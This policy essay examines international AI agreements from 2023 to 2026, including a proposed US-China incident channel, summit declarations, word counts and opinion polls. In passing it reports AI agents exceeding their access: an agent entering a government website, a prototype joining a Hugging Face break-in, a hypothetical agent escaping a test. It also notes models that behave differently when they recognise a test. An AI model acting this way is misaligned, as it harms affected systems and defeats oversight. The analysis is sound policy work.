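On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents should be reported or what should follow an alert.

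Whether the United States would have had reason to use the channel for the incidents of 2026 depends on the definition. Hugging Face is an American company, and the government website that an OpenAI agent entered belonged to Australia, an ally. The United States would have had no reason to use the channel in either case if it covers only harm to the other party. If it covers any serious failure of a country's own models, the United States would have had to tell China about a security lapse at one of the leading American laboratories, possibly before the public knew.

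In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria, one side might misread a technical event as an attack. If an agent escaped a test in California and got into a Chinese power company's network, the company's defenders would see a skilled intrusion from American addresses. A quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating, but a government that had ordered the intrusion could make the same call. Washington would need to support its warning with evidence, such as records of what the agent did, and neither government has promised to share any.

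The developer will usually know about an incident first, so one government can warn the other only as fast as its companies report. California's law gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, and a warning that late would do little to prevent a misunderstanding.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary had listed neither topic. An exchange on testing would be new and useful, since China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes.

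Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The three published accounts of what they agreed on AI differ.

Bessent gave the most specific one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a small drone choosing a target, while the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge is broader than the nuclear statement of 2024 but much vaguer.

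Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the assembled leaders that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but the account presents the idea as Xi's proposal, records no agreement, and mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge.

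The promised November exchange took place if the phrase referred to the leaders' own meeting, as Yonhap had assumed in September. The leaders discussed AI there in an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The talks were supposed to settle the details, but none have been published.

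### The case for a deal between two states

A rule that the United States and China both applied at home would cover almost every frontier model. Most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have no frontier developer to regulate. Two governments can also agree on specific wording more easily than 90 can.

A promise to send a warning is also easier to check than a promise to cooperate. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese hospital and Washington sent no warning, Beijing would know that the United States had broken its promise. It would be harder to show that a government had broken the Bletchley Declaration.

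In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren base their proposed dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical. They also want the channel set up before a crisis, because officials who have never spoken will struggle to trust each other during one.

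Xiao makes a similar case from Beijing, arguing that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while competing. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

### The case against

The maritime talks also show how such channels fail. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to close its channels when relations are worst, which is when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

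The AI dialogue is at least as vulnerable. Bessent handles it together with trade, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new curbs to test the détente. Washington wants to slow China's AI development while asking it to be open about its failures, and Beijing may well decide that such openness would be too damaging.

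A more basic problem, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through. The American testing centre could do part of this work, but its published evaluation of DeepSeek was partly an argument against using Chinese models. It would need to treat its Chinese counterpart as a partner as well as a subject of evaluation.

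Other countries gain little from a private channel between the United States and China. Australia would have no right to a warning under it, and neither would any country where people use a Chinese open model. A broad declaration at least gives those governments a text they can cite. Two powers that want to avoid restricting their own developers might also find it convenient to deal with incidents quietly between themselves.

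The channel would also do nothing to prevent an incident, because it does not require anyone to test a model, contain an agent or stop training. Failures to do those things were behind the Hugging Face attack. The channel is valuable for keeping an accident from becoming a conflict, which is a narrower purpose than Bletchley's but still worthwhile.

On balance, the narrow deal could do more than another declaration because it would have the two governments with the most influence over frontier AI do something specific. So far it has changed about as little as the New Delhi text. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could improve the deal considerably just by naming the two offices that would send and receive the warnings.

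## What the documents share, where they differ and how far concern explains them

Governments and companies agreed to the 13 texts below between November 2023 and November 2026. In the third column, "consensus" means nobody asked for a vote.

| Text | Who agreed | US / China / UK | Nearest words on catastrophe | Main duty and deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first | Yes / yes / yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Cooperate on frontier risks; meet again in 2024 | Nobody |
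| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | UN General Assembly | Consensus | "Accidents and compound threats" | Encourage testing; no deadline | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes / no / yes | None | Support safety institutes; no deadline | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | American and Chinese firms | "Intolerable" risk | Publish a safety framework by February 2025; stop above a risk threshold | Each company |
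| Seoul ministers' statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes / no / yes | "Severe risks" | Propose risk thresholds before February 2025 | Nobody |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | UN General Assembly | Consensus | "Potential risks and challenges" | Help poorer countries build AI capacity; no deadline | One report by the Secretary-General |
| Council of Europe treaty, September 2024 | 21 signatories by October 2026 | Yes / no / yes | None | Assess and reduce risks to human rights, once in force | Conference of the parties |
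| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies | No / yes / no | None | Cooperate on six priorities; no deadline | Nobody |
| UN resolution on the Panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Consensus | "Risks" | Report and meet yearly | General Assembly, which may review both |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes / yes / yes | None | Take note of voluntary projects; no deadline | Nobody |
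| Leaders' call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | No / no / no | AI must stay under human "control" | Explore an international institution; no deadline | Nobody yet |
| US and Chinese statements, September 2026 | Two countries | Yes / yes / no | None | Talk in November 2026; set up a channel for incidents | Each government |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | At least six countries and ten companies | No / no / on the Dutch list | Risks are "inherently global" | Companies keep a way to shut down models; no deadline | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" |

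Only the Council of Europe's treaty would create legal duties, and it is not yet in force. For most of the other texts, nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories kept their promises.

Two of the Seoul texts had the Paris summit as their deadline. Twelve of the 20 companies published a safety framework by about that date, while the ministers never produced their risk thresholds. The companies probably did better because each had to publish its own document, so anyone could list those that had not. The ministers had planned to work on thresholds together, and no single government took the blame when nothing appeared.

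The Seoul ministers also limited their promise. In the text published by the Australian Government, they accept a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. This wording leaves out research prototypes that a company uses only internally, and one such prototype later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Governments may have wanted the phrase mainly to exclude military and intelligence systems, but it also suits developers.

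### Counting the words

Eight of the texts are short enough to count by hand. The copies come from the UK government, the Australian Government, AGORA, the UN General Assembly and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The counts exclude titles but include section headings. The counts for the American-led resolution use the draft of 11 March 2024.

| Text | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" | "Risk" or "risks" | "Safety" | "Development" |
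|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 | 0 | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| US-led UN resolution | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | About 48 |
| Seoul Declaration | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Seoul company commitments | 0 | 3 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 0 | 8 | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Chinese-led UN resolution | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | About 25 |
| UN resolution on the Panel and Dialogue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| New Delhi declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

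The word "catastrophic" appears only once in the eight documents, in the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul ministers called the risks "severe" instead, but they were more specific about dangerous capabilities and referred to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and to Security Council resolution 1540. Governments moved away from the subject only after Seoul, at the later summits.

The UN's texts almost never use the noun "safety". It appears once in the American-led resolution, in the phrase "online safety". The resolution instead repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy", an expression broad enough to cover both a biased hiring program and a model that helps someone make a weapon.

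"Development" is the least reliable of the five words because it has two meanings. In the Seoul ministers' statement, only one of the 17 instances, the mention of the Sustainable Development Goals, concerns the progress of poorer countries. The other 16 refer to such things as building AI, training workers or, in one case, developing chemical and biological weapons.

The same check changes the comparison between Bletchley and New Delhi. New Delhi's total is higher, 11 against 5, but only one of its instances is about economic and social development, compared with four of Bletchley's. New Delhi's other ten concern things like research, workforce training and the creation of voluntary projects. (New Delhi also has one "developmental", which the count leaves out.) The Indian text is still more about access to AI than the British one, since most of its sections deal with spreading the technology,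 but the raw count isn't good evidence for this.

### What the polls measured

If concern drove these documents, it should have risen before governments wrote them. Two long-running surveys allow a rough test. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous.

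| Survey | Sample | More concerned (Pew) or nervous (Ipsos) | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | Bletchley |
| Ipsos, late 2021 | 19,504 in 28 countries | 39% | Bletchley |
| Pew, December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | Bletchley |
| Ipsos, May–June 2023 | 22,816 in 31 countries | 52% | Bletchley |
| Pew, July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | Bletchley |
| Ipsos, April–May 2024 | 23,685 in 32 countries | 50% | Seoul |
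| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | Paris |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | 23,216 in 30 countries | 53% | New Delhi |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | New Delhi |

Concern rose before Bletchley, by 14 percentage points in the United States between December 2022 and summer 2023, and then levelled off. The Ipsos averages track the trend less exactly because the list of countries changed from year to year, but they show the same pattern.

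Neither question is about catastrophe, and someone can be nervous about AI because of their job, their privacy or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults a closer question, how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In mid-2025, with a much smaller sample, the figure was 43%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of 4,415 respondents saw a possible threat to civilisation. They were given a statement to accept or reject, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys, so that figure is probably a little high.

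Researchers' opinions moved less than the public's. The project AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% both in 2022, when 738 researchers took the survey, and in the autumn of 2023, when 2,778 did, though only some of them were asked this question. The 2023 summit therefore followed the public release of ChatGPT and public warnings about AI from well-known scientists, but not a jump in the risk that specialists perceived.

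Differences between countries are a bigger problem for the theory that public concern produced the texts. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited. The lowest figure was 16%, in South Korea, which a year earlier had co-hosted the summit with the most detailed language on severe risk. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but that can hardly explain a 44-point gap. China still signed the Bletchley warning, and the United States has since resisted international rules despite its public's concern.

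### Whether the texts followed the concern

The early documents match officials' concern much more closely than they match public opinion. Sunak heard the warnings in May 2023 and cited them in October, and the Bletchley Declaration then included a warning.

The American ambassador spoke of "existential" challenges at the UN, according to its record of the speech, but the March 2024 resolution does not mention them.

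The wording of the Paris and New Delhi documents is hard to explain by levels of concern. American concern was 51% six months before the Paris summit and 50% eight months before New Delhi, almost the same as in the summer before Bletchley. Bengio's first full report had also come out just before the Paris summit. If concern determined the wording, the Paris statement should have been at least as direct as the Bletchley Declaration.

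One possible defence is that the Paris text matched ordinary people's fears better than the Bletchley declaration did. It covered jobs, disinformation and market concentration, and a general survey question about AI in daily life picks up such worries. This defence has some force for Paris but fails for New Delhi, where the governments identified no particular danger.

A better explanation is that the host and the most powerful guests decide how much of the existing concern goes into a declaration. Macron's search for investment and the change of government in Washington could both have weakened the Paris text without anyone becoming less worried.

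France is also the clearest evidence that concern still matters. Macron still had Mistral and French data centres to promote when he gathered support for the Paris Call in November 2026. Other things had changed since his own summit, including France's relations with Washington, but the summer's AI incidents most directly explain why he returned to a subject he had played down.

### Prestige and industrial policy

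Governments have been open about wanting the attention that hosting a summit brings. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described India as a "key convenor" on AI, the kind of press description a host wants. Prestige explains very well why someone always volunteers to host the next summit and why hosts keep adding signatories after a summit ends. A host that wants many signatories will also remove wording that might deter them.

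Publicity is a poor explanation of Bletchley, though, because a prime minister interested only in publicity would not have restricted the agenda to misuse and loss of control, or risked a fight with his own party over inviting China.

Governments sought investment at all the summits. At Bletchley, Sunak told his guests that they had come to "seize the opportunities" of AI as well as to keep people safe. In Seoul, the ministers added a section on innovation, in which they encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips. South Korea is one of the world's largest chipmakers, so the text fairly clearly reflects the host's industry. In Paris and New Delhi, investment became the main focus. China's interest is just as plain. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) values the country's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion.

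Industrial policy is probably the best single explanation for why the 2025 and 2026 statements contain no warning, since a government asking investors for billions does not want its final statement to dwell on disaster. But most of these governments had the same economic ambitions in 2023, when they signed a warning. The warning disappeared only when those ambitions combined with a change of host and a new government in Washington.

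### Rivalry between the United States and China

China and the United States have tended to produce texts at around the same time. Each led a General Assembly resolution in 2024, and in 2026 China founded its Shanghai organisation a few months before the United States gathered support for the Kyoto Vision. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members of the Shanghai organisation in November, up from 29 in July, although China was the first to approve the agreement domestically.

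Rivalry explains the number of documents better than their content. It cannot explain why both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, or why each let the other's resolution pass.

Smaller states have joined initiatives on both sides of the competition. Indonesia helped found the Shanghai organisation and endorsed the Kyoto Vision. Kazakhstan did both and also signed the leaders' call for control of frontier AI, all within three months. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had said in Shanghai that the Chinese organisation could become a leading institution for the future of AI, according to Xinhua. None of these signatures obliged Kazakhstan to do much, so it could easily keep good relations with everyone. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that the governments on it share a belief about risk.

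Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris but signed the one in New Delhi. The refusal looked like a matter of principle at the time, but the prime minister's spokesperson also told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was "in the UK's national interest", as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. That standard is flexible enough to allow both decisions.

### Company lobbying

Companies clearly influenced the form of the commitments. They prefer voluntary promises, and nearly every text is voluntary. It is harder to show that companies invented the danger to get rules that suited them. Many of the scientists who warned about AI had no company to protect. The industry was also divided, with Meta's chief AI scientist rejecting the extinction statement that three of Meta's competitors signed.

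Lobbying and expressing concern were often the same activity. When Altman, Hassabis and Amodei talked to Sunak in May 2023, they were warning him about a risk and also making themselves the people he would consult about it. No document can show which motive mattered more to them. The companies' later actions are more informative. They signed a promise in Seoul to stop if a risk was intolerable, which would be an odd thing to lobby for if the danger were only marketing. Several then weakened their own pledges to pause once stopping looked expensive.

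### Demands for access from developing countries

At the UN, concern about catastrophe competed with developing countries' fear of being left behind. The Stimson Center noted that they kept returning to this fear in the Security Council's 2025 debate. At the launch of the Shanghai organisation, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and Xi presented the new body as a response to the Global South.

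This explains the General Assembly's resolutions better than concern about catastrophe does, because poorer countries are a majority there and the drafters wanted consensus. It is less convincing for the summits, where the hosts chose the agendas.

Access and safety also overlap more than the speeches suggest. The Stimson Center warned that countries which adopt AI without first building basic cyber defences may become vulnerable faster than they gain capabilities. A declaration that promotes adoption but omits security could therefore harm the countries it is meant to help.

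These explanations mostly account for different documents. Concern about severe risk is the main reason for Bletchley, the ministers' statement and company commitments from Seoul, and the appeals of autumn 2026. Demands for access explain the UN resolutions, and investment and prestige explain Paris and New Delhi. The US-Chinese channel reflects both concern about risk and rivalry. The two governments need it because of dangerous incidents, and they fear misunderstanding each other more because they are rivals.

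### When non-binding agreements change behaviour

Research on other international agreements gives reason to be cautious about good compliance records. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that states often comply with agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. By that standard, even perfect compliance with the New Delhi declaration would show almost nothing about whether it had changed what states do.

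Non-binding promises can work. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998) edited many case studies on environmental agreements and found that governments were sometimes more ambitious when a text was not legally binding, because they were less afraid of failing. Their best example is pollution of the North Sea. In a 1987 political declaration, ministers from the surrounding countries agreed to cut the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching sensitive waters by about half between 1985 and 1995. Most countries met the phosphorus target, but most missed the target for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms. It was useful to know about this failure, and that was possible only because the ministers had set a number and a date.

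Climate diplomacy has examples of both results. In the 1992 climate convention, rich countries accepted a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. American emissions in 2000 were more than a tenth above that level. In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020, in an accord with no legal force. They reached the target two years late, by the OECD's count. The delay angered the recipients, but they had a definite sum to demand. The governments in New Delhi promised no sum for AI, so a country that receives nothing has no agreed amount to demand.

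The fastest progress on nuclear weapons came from two leaders acting in parallel. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Thousands of weapons left service without a treaty or inspections. Both leaders feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its arsenal, so each wanted the other to succeed. The lack of inspections became a problem later, when the United States accused Russia of not having completed its withdrawals.

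The nuclear security summits that began in 2010 are closer to the AI series in form. Besides the joint communiqué, countries made individual pledges. Ukraine promised at the first summit to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next one, and shipped out the last of it in March 2012, days before leaders met again. The Seoul commitments followed the same pattern, as companies with individual tasks and deadlines mostly delivered, while the ministers did not complete their shared task.

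The convention banning biological weapons is the discouraging case. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but in most years since, fewer than half have sent anything. The Soviet Union took part while hiding its weapons programme. Nobody had the authority to check what countries submitted or to penalise those that submitted nothing.

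### When promises replace action

A weak agreement can be worse than none if it leads people to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using survey experiments on environmental policy with members of the public, activists and officials. When companies took modest voluntary steps, support for stricter government rules fell.

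The chemical industry is the obvious precedent for the company commitments. After the disaster at Bhopal in India in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other firms from 1987 to 1996 and found members reduced their pollution more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties, so a company could join to improve its reputation without changing how it ran its factories. The industry later required outside certification.

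Companies could use the Seoul commitments in the same way, but so far the commitments do not seem to have prevented legislation. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all adopted rules for large developers around the time of the summit or later. The warning may apply better to Britain, where governments have relied on voluntary access to models while promising legislation. Ministers might have felt more pressure to legislate if the companies had refused to cooperate.

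Making the texts binding would not by itself solve this. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties. It found little evidence of benefit outside trade and finance, and enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve results. A binding AI treaty with no inspectors or penalties might therefore achieve less than a political promise that sets a deadline and names who is responsible for meeting it.

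### Where the comparison with AI fails

Officials cannot measure how dangerous a model is in the way they can measure the phosphorus in a river or weigh a shipment of uranium. Test results depend on the testers' budget and methods, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A government could therefore set a precise target for AI risk and still not know whether anyone had met it. It can more easily check related facts, such as computing power, how long a company takes to report an incident, or whether outsiders tested a model before staff began using it.

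Time is another difficulty. The North Sea ministers gave themselves until 1995 to keep promises they made in 1987. An eight-year target would be useless for AI systems, which companies replace every few months.

Bush and Gorbachev also controlled the weapons they withdrew, whereas private companies build most frontier models, and a president who signs a declaration cannot simply order those models withdrawn. Ukraine lost some research material when it gave up its uranium, but it received help in return. A company that holds back its best model may lose customers to a competitor within weeks.

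Governments negotiating over AI also have no agreed catastrophe to point to, whereas those negotiating over nuclear weapons knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers still disagree about whether AI could permanently escape human control, so a government that dislikes a proposed limit can always question whether the danger exists. The incidents of 2026 have made the danger harder to question, but they were small compared with the catastrophes people have warned about.

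Of the three fields, biology is the most similar to AI. The same laboratory skills can produce a vaccine or a weapon, a small team can hide its work, and the knowledge spreads easily. Negotiators spent more than six years on inspection rules for the biological weapons convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheating and might expose commercial secrets. AI developers could raise the same two objections, although their largest data centres are harder to hide than a small laboratory.
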